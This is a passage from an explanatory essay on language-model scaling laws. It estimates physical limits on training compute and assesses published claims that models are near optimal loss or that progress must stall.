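Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N is the number of switches per operation. The second term is the energy needed to charge the wires, with one wire charged per switch. It depends on the wires' capacitance per metre (c), their average length (ℓ) and the supply voltage (V). Leakage from idle transistors was negligible.

For operations on 4-bit numbers, Ho and colleagues took N to be between 30 and 3,000. A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch during an operation, but a real chip also needs control circuits. They used voltages from 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. They drew values at random from ranges like these and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule.

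A simple multiplier needs about 16 times as much circuitry to handle numbers with four times as many bits. The estimate is therefore equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit FLOP per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. Chips would take about 16 years to improve that much if their efficiency rose by 40% a year, the rate Rahman reports. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to only 0.4 halvings of the loss gap.

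With chips at this limit, a year of world electricity would provide 2.9 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Ho and colleagues point out that the cost of energy would also set a minimum price for computation, however cheap the chips became. Five years of electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's 2023 price. If hardware at this limit were free and electricity stayed at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 1% of 2026 world output would buy 1.3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

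### Sunlight reaching the Earth

The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or 5.5 × 10²⁴ joules a year. Chips at the CMOS limit could use that energy to perform

5.5 × 10²⁴ J × 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J = 1.6 × 10³⁹ FLOP

This is an extreme budget, since it includes the sunlight that clouds reflect and leaves none for crops or any other use. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Collecting all the Sun's light in space would add roughly another 9 orders of magnitude, enough for five more halvings of the loss gap if γ is 1/6.

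### The Landauer limit

Other kinds of chip could be more efficient than CMOS, but any computer that erases information has to release some heat. A memory cell that holds one bit can be in either of two states. Erasing the bit sets the cell to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one and the cell's entropy falls. Because total entropy can't decrease, the surroundings must gain at least as much, in the form of heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that the least heat per erased bit is

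k·T·ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Cooling the chip lowers the limit, but running the refrigerator uses up at least the energy saved.

Ordinary chips erase bits constantly. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 can come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the gate does not store which pair it was.

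The limit applies to erasures, so converting it to FLOP requires estimating how many bits each operation erases. Davidson and colleagues reason that an operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases at least 8. They assume 10 to cover intermediate steps, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a year of sunlight would power 1.6 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

Lower precision reduces the number of bits erased per operation and raises the CMOS limit. Switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers would allow 16 times as many operations per joule, enough for at most 0.7 more halvings of the loss gap if γ is 1/6. The gain would be that large only if a model trained with 4-bit numbers reached the same loss in the same number of operations as one trained with 16-bit numbers, despite its less exact arithmetic.

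Reversible computing could avoid the Landauer limit. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs from its outputs, so it doesn't have to erase anything. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* reports that ideas from this field already save some energy in existing chips. A full reversible processor would be much harder to build, and Ho and colleagues left such designs out of their estimate. The Landauer limit therefore caps the number of operations per joule only for irreversible computing.

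### How many halvings each budget provides

The table shows how many times each budget would halve the gap if developers had enough text and could run all the chips in parallel, and if the power law continued to hold.

| Budget for one training run | Compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude above 6 × 10²⁶ | Halvings, γ = 0.10 | Halvings, γ = 1/6 | Halvings, γ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of world output, 2026 prices | 6.6 × 10²⁹ | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
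| 1% of world output, projected 2031 prices | 5.3 × 10³⁰ | 3.9 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| World electricity, current chips | 10³² | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| World electricity, CMOS limit | 2.9 × 10³⁴ | 7.7 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Sunlight, CMOS limit | 1.6 × 10³⁹ | 12.4 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| Sunlight, Landauer limit | 1.6 × 10⁴⁴ | 17.4 | 5.8 | 9.7 | 11.6 |

These assumptions are generous. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10³² FLOP would need about 18,000 trillion tokens, 18 times the highest estimate of the stock of public text. The run powered by sunlight at the CMOS limit would need tens of thousands of times that stock. Epoch AI's 2024 study put the latency limit between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, so the larger budgets would require much longer runs or different hardware.

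### Which targets remain out of reach

The next table shows the smallest of these budgets that would meet each target. As before, the published Chinchilla constants give a starting gap of 0.085 nats and γ = 0.154, and the refit gives 0.046 nats and γ = 0.178.

| Target | Published constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal judge needs 100 tokens | 1% of output, 2026 prices | 1% of output, 2026 prices |
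| Gap is 1% of the total loss | World electricity, current chips | 1% of output, 2026 prices |
| Gap is 0.01 nats | World electricity, CMOS limit | 1% of output, 2031 prices |
| Close 90% of the remaining gap | World electricity, CMOS limit | World electricity, CMOS limit |
| Guaranteed regret of at most 0.1 | Sunlight, CMOS limit | World electricity, CMOS limit |
| Direct Approach, middle values | Sunlight, CMOS limit | World electricity, CMOS limit |
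| Ideal judge needs 1,000 tokens | Sunlight, CMOS limit | World electricity, CMOS limit |
| Ideal judge needs 10,000 tokens | Sunlight, Landauer limit | Sunlight, CMOS limit (barely) |
| Guaranteed regret of at most 0.01 | None | Sunlight, Landauer limit |
| Judge guaranteed to be right at most 55% of the time on 1,000 tokens | None | None |

On these figures, closing 90% of the gap is physically possible, but it would take either most of the world's electricity for a year and several times as many chips as exist today, or far better chips. The strictest targets would need more compute than conventional chips could ever provide on Earth.

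With sunlight as the energy source and chips at the CMOS limit, the smallest reachable loss gap is the starting gap divided by 10^(12.4γ), where γ is the scaling exponent.

| γ | Smallest gap, starting from 0.046 nats | Smallest gap, starting from 0.085 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0026 | 0.0049 |
| 0.154 | 0.00056 | 0.0010 |
| 1/6 | 0.00039 | 0.00072 |
| 0.178 | 0.00028 | 0.00052 |
| 0.20 | 0.00015 | 0.00028 |

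The 1,000-token judge requires a gap of 0.003 nats, which is unreachable only with the lowest exponent and the larger starting gap. The 10,000-token judge requires a gap of 0.0003 nats, and whether that is reachable depends on where γ falls within its plausible range. Guaranteeing a regret of 0.01 requires a gap of 0.00005 nats, which no combination in the table achieves.

The required compute depends less on the starting gap than on the exponent γ. If γ is 1/6, starting from 0.085 nats instead of 0.046 adds 1.6 orders of magnitude to the compute for any fixed target. Lowering γ from 1/6 to 0.10 adds 9 to 10 orders of magnitude for the 10,000-token judge. But if the true floor is far below the Chinchilla estimates and the gap is ten times as large, every fixed target needs another 6 orders of magnitude, even with γ at 1/6.

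### An earlier calculation for error rates

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues made a similar comparison in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), before most work on language-model scaling laws. They collected 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and the recognition of names in text. They fitted error rates against computing power on logarithmic axes for the models whose papers gave enough detail.

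The study defined performance so that halving the error rate doubles it. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, the computation for one pass through the network grew as the 9th power of performance, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13.9. When measured by the hardware used for training, the power was about 14 for ImageNet, 7.7 for question answering and around 50 for three of the other tasks. A theoretical argument in the study suggested that the lowest achievable power for this kind of model was 4.

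Extending the ImageNet curve gave the following projections. Thompson and colleagues also fitted an exponential curve, which matched the data about as well but gave much higher costs.

| ImageNet error rate | Compute, power law (FLOP) | Cost, power law | Cost, exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (best in 2020) | 10²³ | $1 million | $1 million |
| 5% | 10²⁸ | $100 billion | $10¹⁹ |
| 1% | 10³⁷ | $10²⁰ | $10¹¹² |

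Even under the power law, reaching a 1% error rate would cost about 800,000 years of world output at its 2026 level. Thompson and colleagues, who did not expect anyone to spend that much, used the projections to show how much more efficient deep learning would have to become. They concluded that progress along existing lines was quickly becoming unsustainable.

The warning about cost was sound, but its estimate of what companies would pay was too low. Developers have since become more efficient and spent far more. A run like Grok 4's uses about 5,000 times the compute in the first row and costs roughly $1 billion. At October 2026 rental prices, 10²⁸ FLOP would cost about $19 billion instead of $100 billion. On ImageNet, Google's CoCa model lowered the error rate to 9.0% by 2022.

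The projections also have the same weakness as Ord's million-fold figure, because the power law for error has no floor. Some ImageNet pictures have wrong or ambiguous labels, so even a perfect classifier would appear to make mistakes. As models approach such a floor, the fitted power rises, which may help explain the values near 50. With a power of 50, halving the error takes about 10¹⁵ times the compute. The projection for recognising names with a 2% error rate was 10⁵² FLOP, which is more than a year of sunlight could power even at the Landauer limit.

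### What changes if the scaling law changes

These budgets limit compute, but they limit progress only as long as the relation between compute and loss stays the same. Thompson and colleagues allowed for changes in this relation by adding a time trend to their ImageNet fit. They found that three years of better algorithms had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, or about 2.2-fold a year, which is close to the more defensible estimates for language models.

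*The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) considers cutting the total loss by about a third, assuming a scaling exponent of 0.048 and no loss floor. Without efficiency gains, this would take around 3,000 times the chips or training time. If efficiency doubled every two years, it would take about 20 years at constant power. But those ten doublings would raise efficiency about 1,000-fold, and CMOS chips can improve only another 207-fold. Better algorithms or another kind of hardware would have to provide the remaining factor of about 5.

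Davidson and colleagues think better software could raise effective compute much further, by about 13 orders of magnitude. They start from an estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime of learning, and assume that a future GPT-6 would use 10²⁹. If each operation were equally useful, the brain would be 5 orders of magnitude more efficient. They add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution probably did not find the best learning method.

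With γ at 1/6, compute savings of thirteen orders of magnitude would halve the remaining loss gap 7.2 times, slightly more than running the best CMOS chips on sunlight would. The two together would meet every target in the table under both sets of constants. At the 1.6-fold to 3-fold yearly savings estimated for past methods, savings of this size would take 27 to 64 years.

The figure is very rough, and the comparison with the brain is about ability rather than loss. People learn to reason and do research with less than a five-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute, yet they predict text much worse than current models do. This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't require a tiny loss gap, but we can't infer much from it about how little compute a machine could use to close the gap.

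A steeper curve would also let these budgets reduce the loss gap further. If a new method raised γ from 1/6 to 1/3, a year of world electricity with current chips would be enough for 5.8 halvings of the gap instead of 2.9. The minimum loss set by the entropy of the text would not change.

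## Checking claims that models are near their best possible performance

Some researchers have argued that language models are close to perfect prediction, or soon will be. Others have argued that slow returns to compute must halt progress. Many of these claims omit a number needed to test them, such as the floor, the exponent or the gap that would count as close. Supplying it is often enough to test the claim.

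### The maximum that Kaplan and colleagues proposed

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their power laws could not both hold at very large scale. They conjectured that the crossing of the two laws gives "an estimate of the point at which Transformer language models reach maximal performance". They put the crossing at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days (8.6 × 10²³ FLOP), 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats.

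One of the laws relates loss to compute, and the other gives the lowest loss that a dataset of D tokens can support:

L = (3.1 × 10⁸/C)^0.050

L = (5.4 × 10¹³/D)^0.095

Kaplan and colleagues thought that most additional compute should go into larger models, so in their recipe the number of tokens grew slowly, as 2 × 10¹⁰·C^0.27 with C in petaflop/s-days. Putting this into the data law gives a loss that falls only as C^(−0.026), about half as fast as the compute law predicts. Beyond some budget, the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than the data could support. The two are equal when

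2.66·C^(−0.050) = 2.12·C^(−0.026)

which happens at about 11,000 petaflop/s-days and 1.67 nats.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" says the most obvious interpretation of the point where its compute and data laws cross is that the laws break down there or earlier. It also conjectures that a model at the crossing may have extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the entropy per token. The paper warns that the numbers could be wrong by an order of magnitude in either direction, and that it has no solid theory for any of the laws. The crossing is fragile, since the paper's formula for training with larger batches, which uses more tokens, moves it to about 110,000 petaflop/s-days and 1.49 nats.

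The crossing depended on tokens growing slowly with compute, which later work traced mainly to the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and tuned small models. At 20 tokens per parameter, tokens grow as C^0.5, and the data law falls almost as fast as the compute law. The two laws then don't cross until beyond 10³⁶ petaflop/s-days, at a loss of about 0.04 nats, which is far below any credible floor. This check is rough because the compute law came from runs that used the old training method, but it suggests that the 2020 crossing reflected how the team trained its models rather than a limit in the text.

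Several training runs have since gone far past the proposed maximum.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.4 |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.7 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 580 |

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss accurately from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, so one power law with a floor described models on both sides of the supposed maximum. Progress continued after GPT-4, as OpenAI's loss on its own code fell from 0.91 to 0.76 nats. The Chinchilla formula also leaves plenty of room for improvement at the crossing, where a compute-optimal model trained with 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP would have a gap of 0.15 nats under the refit, or 0.23 under the published constants.

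It is probably a coincidence that the figure of 1.7 nats nearly matches the floor of 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues later published. The two teams used different text and tokenizers, and the refit raised the Chinchilla floor from 1.69 to 1.82.

The cautious version of the claim has held up better. A law with no floor had to fail eventually, and Kaplan and colleagues suggested a better measure in the same passage. They reasoned that adding random tokens to every test document would raise the loss by a constant that no model could remove. The distance from that constant, which is the loss gap, would then be more meaningful than the total loss, and even a small reduction in the gap might bring a large improvement in quality.

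### Ideal prediction as a limit

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the writer Gwern, contains perhaps the clearest argument that better prediction leads to general intelligence. A model first learns which letters are common, then words, then grammar, and each stage removes less loss than the one before. The loss that remains at the end comes from harder tasks, such as keeping track of who is alive in a story or following an argument. Gwern concludes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

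This is a claim about a limit, and Gwern did not say that GPT-3 was near it. He emphasised how much loss was left to remove and pointed out that GPT-3 was still on the predicted curve after 3,640 petaflop/s-days. He also doubted that the argument would work in practice, because the necessary signal might require more text than exists, the model might need to be 100 orders of magnitude larger, or its design might make the loss level off at a poor value.

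The LessWrong essay *larger language models may disappoint you* questions the optimistic view that more compute and data might push the loss "asymptotically all the way" to the entropy of text, noting that the loss could also bottom out earlier. Under gap = K·C^(−γ), the loss converges on its floor for any positive γ, whether halving the gap takes 32 times the compute or a million times. Convergence in the limit therefore doesn't show how close any actual model is to the floor. Converging on the floor also means converging on the true distribution only if the fitted floor is the entropy of the text and not the floor of one training method.

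The gap would have to be very small to rule out the errors Gwern describes. Confusing "he" and "she" adds less than 0.02 bits per character to a model's loss, and the subtler errors that remain once a model stops making that mistake add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. For a token of 4.7 characters, these limits are 0.065 and 0.0003 nats. A model trained with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have a gap of 0.046 to 0.085 nats, enough to contain about 140 to 260 separate errors of the smaller size. Shrinking the gap enough to guarantee that none remained would take another 12 to 16 orders of magnitude of compute. A model could learn many of these skills much sooner, but its average loss would not be enough to prove it.

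Gwern takes human prediction, at about 0.7 bits per character, as the target, and argues that if a model got below that and its predictions were indistinguishable from a person's, no one could reasonably deny that it understood everything. On loss alone, models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base seem to have gotten below 0.7 bits. But a model can have a lower average loss than people and still do worse on the few words that require careful reasoning, because it can make up for those mistakes by remembering far more names and quotations than any reader.

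The essay also exaggerates how much the loss fell from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Gwern states that it halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits (it is the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10) and the second comes from a formula in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.30, so the fall was 25%. The essay's main argument does not depend on this error, but the improvement that so impressed Gwern came with a much smaller fall in loss than the essay suggests.

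### Theorems about capable agents

There are several theorems about what an optimal or nearly optimal agent must have learned. Whether each one applies to a network with a very low loss depends on the theorem's exact premise.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment with a definite causal structure. Someone may change the environment through local interventions, for example by fixing a variable at one value or shifting it by a constant. The premise is that the agent's policy satisfies

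expected utility ≥ best possible expected utility − δ

after every intervention of this kind and every random mixture of them. Here δ is the regret. Under some further conditions, the agent's choices then determine an approximate causal model of the environment. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ.

A small pretraining gap does not establish this premise. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a fever, and the thermometer reads high for 90% of patients with a fever and 10% of those without one. Someone who studies only the clinic's ordinary records can learn these frequencies perfectly, with a gap of zero, and will correctly give a 90% chance of fever after a high reading.

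Now suppose a nurse dips every thermometer in hot water. All the readings are high, but the chance of fever is still 50%. Treatment is worth 1 if the patient has a fever and 0 otherwise, while waiting is worth 0.7. A doctor who relies on the old 90% figure will choose treatment, with an expected value of 0.5, and incur a regret of 0.2. To avoid this, the doctor must know that fever causes high readings and not the reverse. Richens and Everitt likewise point out that, in their setting, even perfect knowledge of how two variables occur together does not in general reveal which causes the other.

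The regret bound of √(2 × gap) does not help either, because it applies only to the distribution used to measure the gap. Ordinary text describes many interventions, including people faking fevers, so a language model may well learn a lot about causes. Measuring how much it learns requires experiments on changed environments.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use a premise that is easier to satisfy. Their agent receives goals made up of a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of depth n or less, it must satisfy

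chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

where δ is the maximum failure rate relative to the best agent. The environment must be finite, fully visible and unchanging in its rules, and every state must be reachable from every other. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of P with an error of at most

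√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses goals that work as bets for the agent. For example, before trying an action 100 times, the agent might have to commit to either at most 30 successes or more than 30. A competent agent picks the more likely option. If its choice switches as the threshold rises past 40, the action probably succeeds about 40% of the time.

The table shows the goal depth that guarantees an error of at most 0.1 when P is 0.5.

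| Maximum failure rate δ | Lowest success rate, relative to the best agent | Goal depth needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 51 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 101 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 501 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 5,001 |

The theorem does not require near-optimal behaviour. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must still have learned a fairly accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. The theorem's premise also does not involve prediction loss.

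A model's loss gap can be small while its failure rate is high, and vice versa. A perfect predictor of games between chess beginners would reproduce the beginners' blunders, so its gap would be zero even though it rarely beat a strong player. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to achieve goals without improving its base model's predictions. How much we can infer about an agent's predictions from its success also depends on how far ahead its goals extend. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for the immediate result of its next action, nobody can recover any information about the environment's probabilities from its choices.

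To apply the theorem to a trained network, researchers therefore have to measure how well it achieves goals. Richens and colleagues measured this in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's premise for any δ below 1. Yet their method recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as agents learned to achieve deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work, at least in small environments.

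Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version for average performance. Suppose an agent chooses between two bets that win with probabilities ½ + m and ½ − m. If it picks the worse bet with probability w, the share of the best possible success rate that it loses is

δ = w × 4m/(1 + 2m)

With winning chances of 70% and 30%, m is 0.2 and δ is 0.57w. If δ averaged 0.05 on such bets, the agent would choose wrongly at most 9% of the time. An agent with low average regret must therefore distinguish between situations that call for different bets. Nayebi extends the argument to agents that see only part of their environment, and stresses that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must learn distinctions irrelevant to the goals it is tested on.

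*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also relaxes the original conditions. It shows that the result still holds when the agent acts partly at random, although the estimates get worse because such an agent can hide which option it thinks is better. The paper also notes that the goals in the original proof require the agent only to judge which event is more likely when moving at random, not to move around intelligently. Competence at those goals is therefore narrower than the phrase "general agent" suggests.

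All of these theorems can apply to a language model that is not near its loss floor. Applying them requires evidence that the model succeeds at a specified set of tasks in an environment where someone can calculate or estimate the best possible success rate. Finding that rate is feasible for a simulated maze and much harder for the open world.

### The claim that progress must stall

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) argue that raising the reliability of language models to scientific standards is "intractable by any reasonable measure". Their main evidence is the small exponents that Kaplan and colleagues measured. Coveney and Succi round these up to 0.1 and compare them with those of ordinary numerical methods. For a typical method that solves equations on a grid, halving the error in one dimension takes 1.4 times as many grid points. For Monte Carlo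 simulation, which averages random samples, it takes 4 times as many samples. An exponent of 0.1 implies that halving the error takes 1,024 times the resources.

This comparison treats the loss as an error that should reach zero, but the loss on text has a minimum above zero. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that equating loss with error is not entirely correct and call the loss a "pseudo-metric". Critics also objected that the small exponents result from leaving out this nonzero minimum.

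Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reply that including the floor does not help. They write the loss as a floor, which they call a pedestal, plus a part that shrinks with an exponent of 1/3. As resources grow, the floor makes up a growing share of the total loss, so the slope of the total drops toward zero. If the floor is 10% of the initial loss, it outweighs the shrinking part once resources exceed about 729 times their starting level. They conclude that the low exponents are the relevant ones at the scale of real models.

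Succi and colleagues' algebra is right, but it does not support their conclusion. For Chinchilla, under the refit, the slope of the total loss (γ times the gap's share of the loss) is 0.178 × 0.157/1.974 = 0.014, below the range of 0.05 to 0.10 that they discuss. A low slope cannot show that scaling is inefficient, because the slope also falls as the gap closes and would be exactly zero for a perfect predictor.

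Succi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect low exponents. They cite Sharma and Kaplan's formula, in which the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent dimensions needed to describe the data. They take d to be around 100 for language models, which gives an exponent of 0.04, and argue that rough, irregular data would lower it further. However, fits that include a loss floor give exponents near 1/3 for model size and data, which would correspond to a d of about 12. Either the formula does not apply to the gap in this simple form or the estimate of d is too high.

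A weaker version of their complaint is still correct. Their factor of 1,024 for halving the gap is right if γ is 0.10, and even the central estimate of 64 is far larger than the factor for Monte Carlo simulation. Reaching a tiny gap therefore takes an extremely large amount of compute. But whether progress must stall depends on whether useful abilities need a tiny gap.

In the Forethought essay, Ord calls the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", but despite the million-fold figure he does not predict an inevitable halt. He notes that the leading companies had enormous room to increase their spending and that a model that could replace much human labour might justify the cost. If revenue from each generation pays for the next, companies can continue until power, chips or data run out. He also concedes that real-world effects may scale much better than the standard measures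 of quality, so a slowly falling loss need not mean slow progress.

Later results support the concession. Coveney and Succi cited GPT-4.5 as a case of diminishing returns, with no substantial gains in mathematics and science. But the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, states that leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025. OpenAI's o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o, although their losses were nearly equal. The OpenAI model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss only 0.15 nats below GPT-4's.

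### How small improvements can add up

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, describe one way that small improvements can matter a great deal. Suppose a model completes each step of a task correctly with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The longest task it can finish with a success rate of s has about

H = ln s/ln p

steps. At a success rate of 50%, a model with 99% accuracy per step can manage 69 steps. At 99.5% it can manage 138, and at 99.9% it can manage 693. A short test would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, while the length of the task grew tenfold.

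To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but larger ones stayed accurate for many more steps, although the task required no extra knowledge or planning. Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their input included their own earlier ones. Larger models still had this problem, but written reasoning fixed it. DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning could not complete even four steps in one turn, while the related reasoning model R1 completed over 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

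However, the formula alone does not show that lower loss explains the recent growth in task length. Halving the error rate per step doubles the length of the task. If the error rate were proportional to the loss gap, with γ at 1/6, each doubling would take 64 times the compute. When Sinha and colleagues wrote, the evaluator METR had found that the length of software task that models could complete was doubling every seven months. Under this assumption, effective compute would have had to grow about 1,250-fold a year. METR's November 2026 estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months would require a million-fold increase a year. No estimate of progress in hardware and algorithms comes close. The errors that matter for these tasks must therefore have fallen much faster than the average gap, and the most likely reason is training after the prediction stage.

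*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), however, finds that larger models know more at the start of a long factual answer but deteriorate faster as they write. On one set of questions, moving from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 1.7-billion-parameter one cut the initial knowledge gap from 63.0% to 38.3% but raised the measure of deterioration from 13.9% to 48.5%. This is a problem for long answers, but performance still improved with size, as the share of supported facts rose from 37.1% to 51.7%.

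Some errors will remain no matter how much compute developers use. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* argues that uncertainty left by the available context limits performance on every task. For example, "you" translates into French as "tu" or "vous" depending on who is speaking to whom, so a model without that information cannot reliably choose the right one. More context would resolve that case, but other requests are inherently ambiguous and have no single right answer. If a system stops improving on such a task, the cause may be ambiguity in the task rather than a limit of scaling.

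*Coupled Scaling* (2026) suggests comparing differently structured systems to find the cause of an apparent plateau in performance. If another system does better on the same data, the limit came from the original system. Irreducible noise becomes a more plausible explanation only when several well-chosen systems approach the same floor over a long range of resources. Nobody has yet published such a comparison for the largest language models.
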